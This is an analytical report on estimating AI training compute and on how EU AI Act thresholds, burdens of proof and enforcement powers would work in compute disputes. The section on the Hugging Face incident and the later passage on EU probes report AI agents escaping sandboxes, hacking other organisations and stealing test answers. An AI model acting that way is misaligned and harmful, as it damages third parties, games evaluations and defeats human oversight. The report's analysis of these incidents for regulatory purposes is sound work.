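Even so, the statements are hard to reconcile with some well-known outside figures. The 10^27 FLOP figure that EconoTimes attributes to David Sacks is at least ten times too high for most of the 2026 Claude models, though it could be right for the largest.

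Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models on LessWrong, made a more careful guess and has since revised it. He first put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. Those inputs do give 3.0 × 10^26. In his reply to backslashN, he suggests 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25.

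The revision shows that an error in a model's estimated size produces a larger error in its estimated compute. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so estimated compute rises with the square of the size. Cutting the parameter count by 31% roughly halves the compute estimate, and halving the tokens per parameter halves it again.

Nesov inferred the size partly from Anthropic's prices, assuming its chips reached 60–70% of capacity when serving users. He now thinks utilisation could be about 40%. Lower utilisation makes each answer cost more to produce, so the same price implies a smaller model. The price-based estimate of GPT-5's size has the same weakness.

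Part of the revision reflects only a change in assumed precision, from 8-bit training in Nesov's first figure to 16-bit in his second. His hardware estimate therefore fell only by half, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, while his FLOP estimate fell to a quarter. His forecast for the next large Claude model fell from 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit to 1.5 × 10^27 in 16-bit. Those two runs would take nearly the same machine time on Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which he says are 4.4 times faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit.

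McCandlish's statement doesn't test the outside figures for Anthropic's biggest models. An earlier LessWrong estimate put Claude Mythos 5 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Nesov notes that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could all be over 10^26 FLOP without contradicting McCandlish. Nesov's working assumption for Fable 5 is now 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but nothing Anthropic has published confirms or excludes it.

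Kaplan attributes the low totals to better algorithms, which he says have driven most of the recent gains. According to 机器之心, he expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, provided that AI keeps making research more productive. This is a forecast, and his company, Anthropic, wants regulators to look beyond compute. If he is right, outsiders who infer compute from how good a model is will overestimate it by more each year. Anthropic's expectations have also shifted. When it corrected Mollick in 2025, it said its future models would be "much bigger", but 21 months later most of them were still under 10^26.

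### Did the threshold miss the Hugging Face incident?

The one practical example that McCandlish gave of the harm done by a high threshold, as IT之家 reports, was the hack of Hugging Face.

The hack is well established. In *AI #179 Part 1*, thezvi recounts that OpenAI left an internal research model unsupervised for a week during a cybersecurity test, with its safeguards against hacking lowered. The model broke out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and used a swarm of agents to hack into Hugging Face and get the answers to the test. OpenAI took a week to notice and has since permanently shut the model down.

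It is less clear why the law didn't apply. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold". This may not refer to the compute threshold. SB 53 requires reports only of critical safety incidents, and losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. A hack that hurt nobody could therefore fall outside the law however much compute the model had used.

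Comments to Pho by Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, give some support to this second reading. Wiener thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. But SB 1047 also had a threshold of 10^26 operations, so it would not have covered a model below that. Its definition of a safety incident was broader than SB 53's. The changes Newsom proposed on 18 November also include wider incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

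If McCandlish is right, an OpenAI research model able to hack another company took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which would count strongly against Sacks's 10^27. But his claim comes from a competitor and is so far unconfirmed. Anthropic says that it can't see other developers' training compute, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a figure for this model. McCandlish may know more than he has said, perhaps from officials who looked at the case.

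### Which way the errors ran

The table collects the cases in which someone published an outside estimate and the developer's own information allows a comparison.

| Case | Outside figure | Figure from developer's information | Outside figure too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10^26 | 1.4–3.6 × 10^25, converted from cost | 3 to 7 times |
| Most 2026 Claude models | 10^27, for "leading" models | Below 10^26 | More than 10 times |
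| Claude Opus 4 series | 3 × 10^26 | Below 10^26, if it is among the "most" | More than 3 times |
| DeepSeek-R1, post-training share | 20% | 5% | 4 times |
| Qwen-2.5 72B, from test scores | 1.5 × 10^25 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.9 times |
| Llama 3.2 1B, the Commission's likely Model H | 6.5 × 10^23 | 6.6 × 10^22 | Up to 10 times |

All six errors are overestimates, but the sample is small and skewed. Anthropic contacted Mollick because his figure was too high. If he had guessed 10^25, a third of the true figure, the company would have had no obvious reason to correct him. Underestimates may be just as common but go uncorrected.

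Epoch AI may have underestimated GPT-4.5's training compute. Its estimate from test scores, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, is about half the lowest figure that its information on the cluster supports. The LessWrong discussion *how to update if pre training is dead* estimates 3 × 10^26 FLOP, based on 100,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation, or 6 × 10^26 if OpenAI trained in 8-bit. If the cluster evidence is right, the estimate from test scores was between two and nine times too low. OpenAI hasn't published a figure that would settle the question.

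Nobody appears to have compared a large set of outside estimates with figures that developers disclosed later. The closest substitutes are tests that Epoch AI and Li ran on their own methods, which found typical errors of a factor of 2.2 for compute and 1.5 for model size. Developers' choices about what to correct affect these tests less, but the tests depend on models whose details are public, mostly ones that anyone can download, and the disputed models are mostly closed. Nesov's original figure for the Opus 4 series was off by a factor of about four if his revised guess is right, which is a larger error than either test would suggest.

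Estimates from test scores run too high for efficient developers, and those companies are also the most likely to publish figures, since a low figure is good publicity. This is a better reason than the table to expect overestimates. DeepSeek gained a reputation for training cheaply from its $5.6 million figure, and McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than other companies.

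DeepSeek also had a legal reason to be careful about what it said about its hardware. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with American export rules and could sell it to China until October 2023. A company that had also used banned chips would have had a reason not to disclose them. This isn't evidence that DeepSeek used banned chips, but it is a reason to look for evidence beyond the company's own account of the GPU hours it reported.

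Anthropic's motives are mixed. Its figure supports its proposal for a threshold of 10^25 and its argument that regulators should test what models can do. But McCandlish accepted that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, and that disclosure hurts a company competitively. An admission that brings a company more regulation is stronger evidence than a boast, although here the same sentence is an admission and a boast.

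None of the Claude figures comes with the token counts, chip-hours or model sizes that made it possible to check V3. That may change, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to take in embedded evaluators, outside experts with much the same access as staff, according to 机器之心. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans for them to monitor key metrics, including how the company divides its compute between different kinds of work. If they also recorded the compute for each model, they could check McCandlish's "most" against the training logs.

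## Who has to prove that a model is over the threshold

Outside estimates are often wrong and developers publish only the figures they choose, so the outcome of a dispute may depend on who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the EU's AI Act, if a provider disputes that its model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the European Commission probably has to prove it. If the provider accepts that it was, the law presumes that the model is a systemic-risk model, and the provider has to bring evidence against the presumption.

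No court appears to have applied either rule to an AI model. The closest decided cases are about online platforms, which also take on extra duties when they pass a numerical threshold. The EU's General Court decided those cases. It hears companies' challenges to Commission decisions, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

### Proving the FLOP count

The provider will usually supply the evidence that its own model is over the threshold. Its notice to the Commission must give the compute to two significant figures, such as 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how it reached the figure.

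The harder case is a provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 and sends no notice. The European Commission believes it can then designate the model itself and fine the provider for failing to notify, but only if the model met the legal condition for systemic risk. The Commission would therefore have to prove that the model met that condition. The order of proof is the same under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest online platforms. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the Commission first proves the facts behind a presumption, and the burden then moves to the company. The competition lawyer Schrepel (2026) points out in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that the authority also has to prove an infringement in EU competition law.

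A provider that disputes the FLOP count only has to show that the Commission's proof is too weak, but to rebut the presumption it has to produce strong evidence of its own.

A provider can also argue both points. In its July 2023 notice under the DMA, TikTok's owner ByteDance argued that it had not met one of the thresholds and that, even if it had, its evidence rebutted the presumptions. An AI provider that sends no notice may lose the second argument, because under the AI Act providers submit evidence against the presumption with their notification. A developer whose estimate is just under 10^25 might therefore do better to notify anyway, explain why it thinks its model is below the threshold, and include evidence about the model's capabilities in case the Commission disagrees.

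The Commission can also designate a model under Annex XIII using other evidence, without having to prove the FLOP count. But it gains more by proving the count, because a provider that should have notified the Commission has had the extra duties since the model met the condition and may already be in breach. A provider designated under Annex XIII has those duties only from the day the Commission informs it.

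### Rebutting the presumption

According to the guidelines, a provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model doesn't match the most advanced models. The European Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the number of parameters and how they prepared the data. The model is compared with the most advanced models at the time of the notice, so the standard rises as models improve.

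The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. This should help the provider of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026, when some developers may be using many times as much. But a small excess won't be enough alone, because Anthropic says that some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP.

A provider can't rebut the presumption by arguing that safety measures, such as refusing dangerous requests, make its model low-risk, because in the Commission's view the underlying risk remains and the provider must keep managing it. The provider can cite the same measures later to show that it is meeting its duties. Removing biology papers from the training data might be a better argument than a refusal filter, because it changes what the model can do, and the Commission lists data curation among the relevant information. But a model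 that was weak only in biology could still match the most advanced models overall.

The extra duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts them, the provider must notify it again when the relevant facts change substantially or the information behind the decision turns out to have been substantially incomplete or misleading. In either case the Commission can reverse its decision.

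### The rebuttal test in ByteDance

The Commission appears to have borrowed its test from the DMA. Its sentence placing the burden on AI providers comes almost word for word from recital 23 of that law. As under the DMA, it will ask whether a provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The leading judgment on that test is the EU General Court's *Bytedance v Commission* (2024).

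Under the DMA, the Commission presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it passes thresholds for financial size, number of users and how many years it has had that many users. The user thresholds are 45 million monthly users in the EU and 10,000 business users a year. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in 2022. ByteDance accepted in court that it had passed every threshold, but argued that the presumption was wrong in its case. For example, it said that its market value came mainly from China and that its revenue in the EU was low.

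In ByteDance's case, the EU General Court held that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that its evidence calls the presumptions in the Digital Markets Act (DMA) into question. The court relied on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in the DMA, and rejected ByteDance's argument that doubts or initial evidence should be enough to make the Commission open a full investigation. The company doesn't have to disprove the presumptions conclusively, and its evidence need not be numerical as long as it relates directly to them.

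According to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, the court also found that the Commission was wrong to dismiss ByteDance's low EU revenue as irrelevant. ByteDance still lost, partly because it had no evidence that barriers in Europe stopped it from using its wealth there. Other companies have succeeded. The Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its web browser outright, and dropped Apple's iMessage and three Microsoft services after investigating them.

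ByteDance has appealed to the Court of Justice. On 15 October 2026 Andrea Biondi, an advocate general who advises the court, recommended dismissing the appeal. The judges follow such advice in about four out of five cases and should rule in the coming months, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*. Biondi would keep the standard of proof but require arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". In his view, the Commission would have to investigate if a company met that standard.

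Schrepel searched 1,061 EU judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in this one. In competition law, the authority bears the burden of proof and a company can bring new evidence to court. Schrepel objects that the DMA reverses both rules.

A court might not apply the same test to an AI model, for three reasons:

- The AI Act requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that a model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The word "manifestly" comes from the Commission's guidelines, which aren't binding. A provider could argue that the standard should be lower without it. The Commission could reply that the Act's wording otherwise closely follows the DMA's, including the word "exceptionally", on which the General Court also relied.
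- Under the DMA, strong arguments usually lead to an investigation. The AI guidelines describe only acceptance or rejection, so the same standard could decide the whole case.
- TikTok had nearly three times the threshold number of users, and ByteDance didn't dispute the figure in court. The judgment is good evidence on how to rebut a presumption, but it can't help decide whether a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP or 1.1 × 10^25.

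### Zalando and the company that couldn't separate its numbers

The best precedent for a disputed number is a case brought by Zalando, a German online fashion shop. The Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Zalando sells its own stock and also lets other companies sell on its site, but only the other companies' sales make it a platform under the DSA. The legal test was therefore how many people had seen information from those companies.

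More than 83 million people used Zalando's site each month. Zalando argued that only about 30 million of them counted, a figure it based on the value of outside sellers' sales. But it couldn't tell which visitors had seen the outside sellers' information. When both Zalando and an outside seller sold a product, the site had a single page for it, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size.

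The General Court held in September 2025 that the Commission could treat all 83 million as users of Zalando's platform (Court of Justice of the EU, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-348/23*, 2025). Zalando said it would appeal (Courthouse News). No ruling on an appeal appears to have followed.

A similar problem could easily arise with training compute. Suppose a developer's chips performed 1.3 × 10^25 operations while it was working on a model. The developer says that 4 × 10^24 of them went into failed experiments and safety evaluations, which the Commission excludes, but it has no record of which jobs did what. On the reasoning in Zalando, the Commission could count all 1.3 × 10^25. With good job logs, the developer could have proved a total of 9 × 10^24 and stayed below the threshold.

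This seems a fair result for compute that plausibly went into the model, since only the developer could have kept the records. The argument weakens as the total includes more unrelated work. Any of Zalando's 83 million visitors might have seen an outside seller's information, but the operations a chip used to answer customers' questions didn't train the new model, so counting a company's whole fleet of chips this way would be unreasonable.

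The cases differ in two other ways. Zalando itself had given the Commission two user figures (Euronews, 2025), and the parties seem to have disagreed only about which users counted. In an AI case they might also disagree about the total, particularly if it came from satellite images. Zalando's alternative figure was also weak, because the value of sales is a poor guide to how many people saw a page. A developer that had lost its job logs but could still count operations from checkpoints would have a much better alternative.

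A company can settle the number by publishing it, as Amazon did. It had published a figure above 45 million users before it challenged its designation under the DSA (*Amazon EU v Commission*, EU General Court, 2025). A developer that has announced its compute, as Meta did with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, would similarly find it hard to argue later that the figure was too high.

### When the counting method is in doubt

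Zalando also complained that there was no clear method for counting users. The Commission could have set one in a delegated act, a binding measure it adopts under powers in the original law, but hadn't done so by March 2025, Euronews reported. The General Court nevertheless rejected Zalando's argument that the rules were too uncertain.

A week later, companies won a case about counting users. The Commission charges the largest platforms a yearly supervisory fee that depends partly on their numbers of users, and TikTok and Meta each challenged their fees. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the EU General Court annulled the fee decision because the Commission had adopted its counting method in the decisions that set the fees, when it should have used a delegated act. The court kept the decision in effect for a limited time so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

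AI developers could use this ruling to challenge Annex A.1 of the guidelines, which sets out what counts as training compute but isn't a delegated act. The invented model's total was 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP with the discarded synthetic text and 9.6 × 10^24 without it. Its developer could argue that the Commission may not decide the model's status through a rule that appears only in guidelines.

This argument is reasonable but would probably fail for most models. The fee cases concerned specific provisions on how to calculate a payment. In an AI case, the Commission could say that it was applying the Act's own words, "cumulative amount of computation", and using the guidelines only to explain them. The court would then have to decide what those words mean, as it did with "users" in Zalando. The argument is stronger where the Act leaves the answer open, as it does for discarded synthetic data, but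 it has no force for a model whose pre-training alone took 3 × 10^25 operations.

### Old evidence and poor reasons

The Commission can also lose because its own work is poor. In June 2026 the EU General Court's *Meta Platforms v Commission* (2026) upheld Meta's gatekeeper status for Messenger but annulled it for Marketplace, Facebook's service for buying and selling goods. The Commission had relied on old data and given insufficient reasons, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1078/23* (2026). It's unclear whether either side has appealed. In October The Straits Times still described Meta as challenging both designations, although Meta had already won on Marketplace.

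The age of the data matters less for a FLOP count than for a user count, because a platform can lose users but a model's cumulative compute can only grow. A reliable figure of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP from last year still puts the model over the threshold. Evidence about capabilities goes out of date much faster, because the model is compared with the most advanced models at the time of the notice. If the Commission relied on last year's benchmark scores to reject a provider's arguments, its decision would be open to much the same criticism as the Marketplace decision.

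### What a probability is worth

In all these cases the courts had a definite number. An outside estimate of training compute is a range, so the court would have to decide how much of the range must be above the threshold.

Take an estimate with a median of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and a 90% interval of a factor of three either way, from 4 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^25. Assume that the uncertainty is log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the compute follows a bell curve. The calculation then has three steps:

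1. In a bell curve, the 90% interval reaches 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle. The standard deviation is therefore ln(3) ÷ 1.645, or 0.668.
2. The threshold is ln(1.2), or 0.182, below the median. Dividing by 0.668 gives 0.27 standard deviations.
3. About 61% of a bell curve is above a point 0.27 standard deviations below its middle.

The model therefore has about a 61% chance of being over the threshold. If the Commission designated 100 models on evidence like this, it would wrongly designate about 39 of them.

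The table shows how high the median must be to reach a given probability, depending on how precise the estimate is.

| 90% interval | 50% chance of being over | 75% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 1.3 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Within a factor of 3 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Within a factor of 10 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

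The factors of 3 and 10 match Epoch AI's Confident and Likely labels, respectively. With a Confident estimate, the median would have to be at least 3 × 10^25 for the Commission to be 95% sure that the model is over the threshold.

EU courts don't express the standard of proof as a percentage, and the "high degree of plausibility" in ByteDance applies to the company's rebuttal, not to the Commission's proof of the number. If the rule were "more likely than not", as in most American civil cases, a 61% probability would be enough. But 61% would be a poor basis for a fine, and probably for a designation that depended on the FLOP count, though it is a very good reason to ask the developer for its records.

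More estimates of the same quality wouldn't help much. A second, independent estimate with the same median and interval would raise the probability that the model is over the threshold only from 61% to 65%, and reaching 95% would take 37 such estimates. In practice they wouldn't be independent, because outsiders often start from the same leak or the same remark about cost. A more precise estimate would help far more. If the developer's records gave the same 1.2 × 10^25 to within a factor of 1.3, the probability would be 87%.

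The 61% also assumes that estimates of this kind are right on average. Information that developers later released suggests that these estimates tend to be too high, although the sample is small and skewed. If they are typically 1.5 times too high, the corrected median is 8 × 10^24 and the probability falls to 37%. An expert witness who gave only the 61% would leave out this possible bias, which might be the most important uncertainty.

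Developers have a similar problem before training ends, when they must decide whether to notify. They should notify if they can reasonably foresee that they are "reasonably likely", in the European Commission's words, to cross the threshold. Suppose a developer expects to use 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, with a 90% interval of about 10% either way. It then has roughly a 19% chance of crossing the threshold. It is unclear whether that counts as "reasonably likely", and the Commission's 30% margin doesn't settle this, because it covers only how accurate the estimate must be.

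### Missing and refused records

If a developer doesn't produce a record, the Commission could infer that the record would have shown a higher figure. The strength of that inference should depend on why the record is missing.

Suppose the Commission has the 61% estimate and asks for the log of tokens the model processed, and the developer refuses. The refusal is evidence that the model is over the threshold only if developers over the threshold refuse more often than those below it. If they refuse twice as often, the probability rises from 61% to 76%. If both groups refuse equally often, for example because they all treat token counts as trade secrets, the probability stays at 61%. For a refusal alone to raise it to 95%, developers over the threshold would have to refuse about twelve times as often.

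A developer's refusal to hand over its training log should count as some evidence that the model is over the threshold, but it shouldn't replace an estimate. The refusal is stronger evidence if the Commission has offered to keep the log confidential, because a developer that only wanted to protect its secrets would have less reason to refuse. Deleting a log after the Commission has asked for it should count much more heavily against the developer than losing it in a routine clear-out two years earlier. A developer that lost its log that way would still have to explain why it hadn't kept a total, since the Commission expects providers to keep track of their compute.

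Unlike an inference from a refusal, the approach in Zalando doesn't depend on what the company was trying to hide. The company couldn't support the lower number it wanted the Commission to use, and the court didn't suggest that it was concealing anything. For compute, this approach works best when the total is well established and the developer wants to exclude part of it. An inference from a refusal is more useful when the total is unknown.

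A developer that withholds a record may also be unable to use it later. Wolters Kluwer reports that in ByteDance, the General Court held that a company can't use evidence in court to rebut the DMA's presumptions if it didn't first give that evidence to the Commission. Under the same rule, an AI provider that withheld its benchmark results couldn't use them in court to rebut the AI Act's presumption. It is less clear that the rule would cover a token log proving that the model was below 10^25 FLOP, because the log would challenge the FLOP count, and companies may bring new evidence to court in competition cases.

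A business that modifies someone else's model needs the original's training compute to apply the one-third rule, but the original developer may never have published the figure. If the business can't know or estimate it, the European Commission sets a default threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

The default threshold can be much stricter than one based on the true figure. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a business that didn't know this would become a provider at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25, even though it had withheld no information. It could reasonably ask the Commission to get the true figure from the original developer before treating it as a provider.

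## How the European Commission investigates and decides

When a FLOP count is disputed, the European Commission can use its powers under the AI Act to demand records and inspect models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the steps it must take before imposing a fine. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). No dispute about compute appears to have gone through these steps, so how they would work in one has to be inferred from the text.

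Suppose the developer in the earlier example estimates its model's training compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and sends no notice, but the Commission suspects that the true figure is 1.2 × 10^25.

### Notification

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The duty usually arises before training starts, because the Commission expects developers to have estimated the total by then. If a plan approved on 1 March puts a model at 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the notice is due by 15 March, even if the run begins in June.

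The notice has to explain the estimate and give it to two significant figures, though the second digit means little because of the 30% margin. A reported 1.3 × 10^25 could stand for anything from 9.1 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^25.

The hypothetical developer sent no notice because its estimate was below the threshold. But if its required running total indicated 1.1 × 10^25 in July, the two-week notice period began then. A dispute about a late notice would therefore depend on dates as well as totals, and staff messages about the running total could matter as much as the training plan.

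Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. Customers and competitors can use the list to check a model's status, though the article does not require it to include compute figures.

### Alerts, insiders and complaints

If a provider sends no notice, someone else, such as the scientific panel, has to raise the question. The panel is a group of 60 independent experts that the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. It can send an alert to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, if it has "reason to suspect" that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, according to RGPD's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*.

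An alert requires much less than proof. An outside estimate that gave a model a 61% chance of being over the threshold would probably justify one. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members, to support an alert. If a third of the members, or 20, agree, the panel can instead ask for a request for information to be sent to the provider. The AI Office has two weeks to act on a complete alert or close it.

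Insiders can report to the AI Office through an online tool that has run since late November 2025, described on the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page. They can attach documents, stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions. The tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, and *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* shows that the EU's whistleblower directive covers these reports.

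An engineer who attached the job scheduler's log to a tip would give the AI Office better evidence than any satellite image. But few people may have had access to that log, so using it openly could expose the engineer. The AI Office could protect its source by using the tip to write a precise request for the same log, then relying on the copy the company supplies.

Businesses that build on a model can also complain, but only about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*. The duty to notify is in Article 52, so these businesses couldn't complain about a missing notice. They could complain that the developer hadn't done the risk evaluations that Article 55 requires for systemic-risk models, and the AI Office would then have to work out whether the model was over the threshold.

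### Which power reaches the training logs

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, informal talks with providers are the AI Office's "first tool of choice", and the Office uses formal powers only when talks aren't enough.

The European Commission could formally request training logs under Article 91. According to its *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask a provider for its required documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. The article doesn't mention logs, but it would cover token counts, checkpoint records and job schedules because the Commission would need them to decide whether a provider should have sent a notice. The power applies to providers of any general-purpose model, so the invented developer couldn't refuse on the ground that its model was below 10^25, which is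 the point in dispute.

When the Commission requests information, it must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, specify the information required, and warn of the fines for false answers. If it demanded all training records, the provider could object that most of them weren't necessary. It would do better to ask for the tokens processed at each stage, the number of active parameters, the synthetic text generated (including discarded text) and the chip-hours of each job.

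On its wording, Article 91 reaches the provider of the model but not the cloud company that rented out the chips and has its own record of the hours used. It covers information needed to assess the model provider's own compliance, so an original developer could object if the Commission used it only to find out whether another company's modification had passed the one-third threshold.

The European Commission's *Article 92* page describes a second power, to evaluate the model itself. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it needs one of two grounds. The first is investigating the systemic risks of systemic-risk models, but in a threshold dispute it is not yet settled whether the model is one. The second is assessing compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, so the Commission would normally have to request the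 logs before it could request access to the model.

Under the implementing regulation, access can include programming interfaces, source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's employees have, and it can order the provider to stop logging what the inspectors do.

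Probably none of this covers the training logs. The listed items mostly concern a finished model and the machines it runs on, which may not be the ones that trained it. The Commission could point out that providers must give access to "all the elements" of the model needed for the evaluation, and that one purpose of an evaluation is to check compliance. A provider could answer that a log is a record about the model, not an element of it. The provider's reading seems slightly stronger, but the Commission has little reason to test it while it can use Article 91.

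Access to the model is still useful for checking the provider's answers. Suppose inspectors examine the invented developer's weights and find 100 billion parameters, all active for every token. By the simple operation count, pre-training would cross 10^25 FLOP after about 16.7 trillion tokens. The developer's figure of 9 × 10^24 is right if it trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the Commission's 1.2 × 10^25 is right if it trained on 20 trillion. Inspectors can confirm the model's size from the weights, but they have to get the number of tokens from the records.

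### The Commission's experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through a public call or a procurement procedure, or directly from the scientific panel, according to Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti*.

To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider:

- any ownership, management, staff or resources shared with a provider;
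- contracts with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months;
- earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission.

A consultant to a competitor is therefore as open to question as a consultant to the developer. Such ties are factors to weigh and don't automatically disqualify anyone. That flexibility may be necessary because many people who have run very large training jobs learned to do so at one of a few companies. A separate rule bars members of the scientific panel, during their two-year term, from employment or contracts with a provider that could affect their independence.

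A provider can object to an expert by sending "reasoned observations". The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria. This appears to be a higher standard than the "high degree of plausibility" that ByteDance had to reach. There is no provision for pausing the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection. The regulation refers to the wrong paragraph when it describes these objections, apparently by mistake.

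This kind of objection also concerns the expert, not the expert's calculation. If the expert assumed 50% utilisation for a run that reached 20%, the provider would have to raise the error informally or wait for the Commission's preliminary findings.

### Opening proceedings

The implementing regulation governs evaluations and fines, but not the separate decision that a model is a systemic-risk model, which the Commission can take under Article 52 without opening proceedings. When the Commission plans to reject a provider's arguments against that status, it has committed in its guidelines to share a draft of the decision in advance and give access to the file, but the guidelines set no minimum time to reply. A developer could therefore have to argue about the same FLOP count twice, first over the model's status and later over a fine.

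The Commission can send requests and evaluate a model without opening proceedings, but it must open them before it can adopt a fine. In urgent cases it can impose interim measures earlier, including keeping a model off the market, if it has prima facie evidence of a breach and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A disagreement about compute would rarely meet that test on its own.

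The first investigations under these powers are about containment. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, to ask leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission later sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Euronews reporting relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

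Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 5 December, no formal case appears to be open against either company, and neither investigation is reported to concern compute.

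Lawyers quoted in the coverage of those cases argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts internal testing beyond the Commission's reach, which could affect compute disputes. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or development before they go on the market. A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and kept it in-house could make the same argument for not notifying the Commission. The Commission could reply that the duty to notify can arise before training ends, and so before the model is on the market. That reply is strongest against a developer that planned to release the model.

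### Replying in writing

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The March 2026 draft set a minimum of 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

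The reply can't exceed 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each. That is nearly 40,000 words, which is ample for disputing a compute estimate. Annexes don't count towards the limit if they are purely evidential and proportionate. Token logs clearly qualify, but an expert report arguing that some kinds of compute should be excluded probably doesn't. The provider should therefore make that argument in the main text and use the annexes for the supporting calculations.

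Time is the tighter constraint, because the provider has three weeks to check the Commission's calculation, brief outside experts and let them read the file. Documents that aren't in an official EU language also need a faithful translation, which could be a lot of work for a developer with internal records in Chinese.

The implementing regulation does not provide for an oral hearing. The AI Act requires only "an opportunity to be heard", and according to the regulation's preamble, written replies balance that right against efficiency. Companies have more opportunity to respond under EU competition procedure, where Commission Regulation 773/2004 gives them at least four weeks to reply in writing to the Commission's objections and lets them ask for an oral hearing.

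The lack of a hearing puts the provider at a disadvantage in a dispute about compute. Many errors in a FLOP estimate are easy to explain once someone asks the right question, such as whether a peak speed was for 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. At a hearing, the provider's engineers could explain the error and answer officials' doubts immediately, whereas in writing they have to guess what those doubts will be. The regulation doesn't forbid meetings, but a provider has no right to one.

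### Who can see the evidence

The provider can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with business secrets removed. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the unredacted documents on the file, under terms that forbid them to share the contents with the provider. The provider's own staff can't see the unredacted documents.

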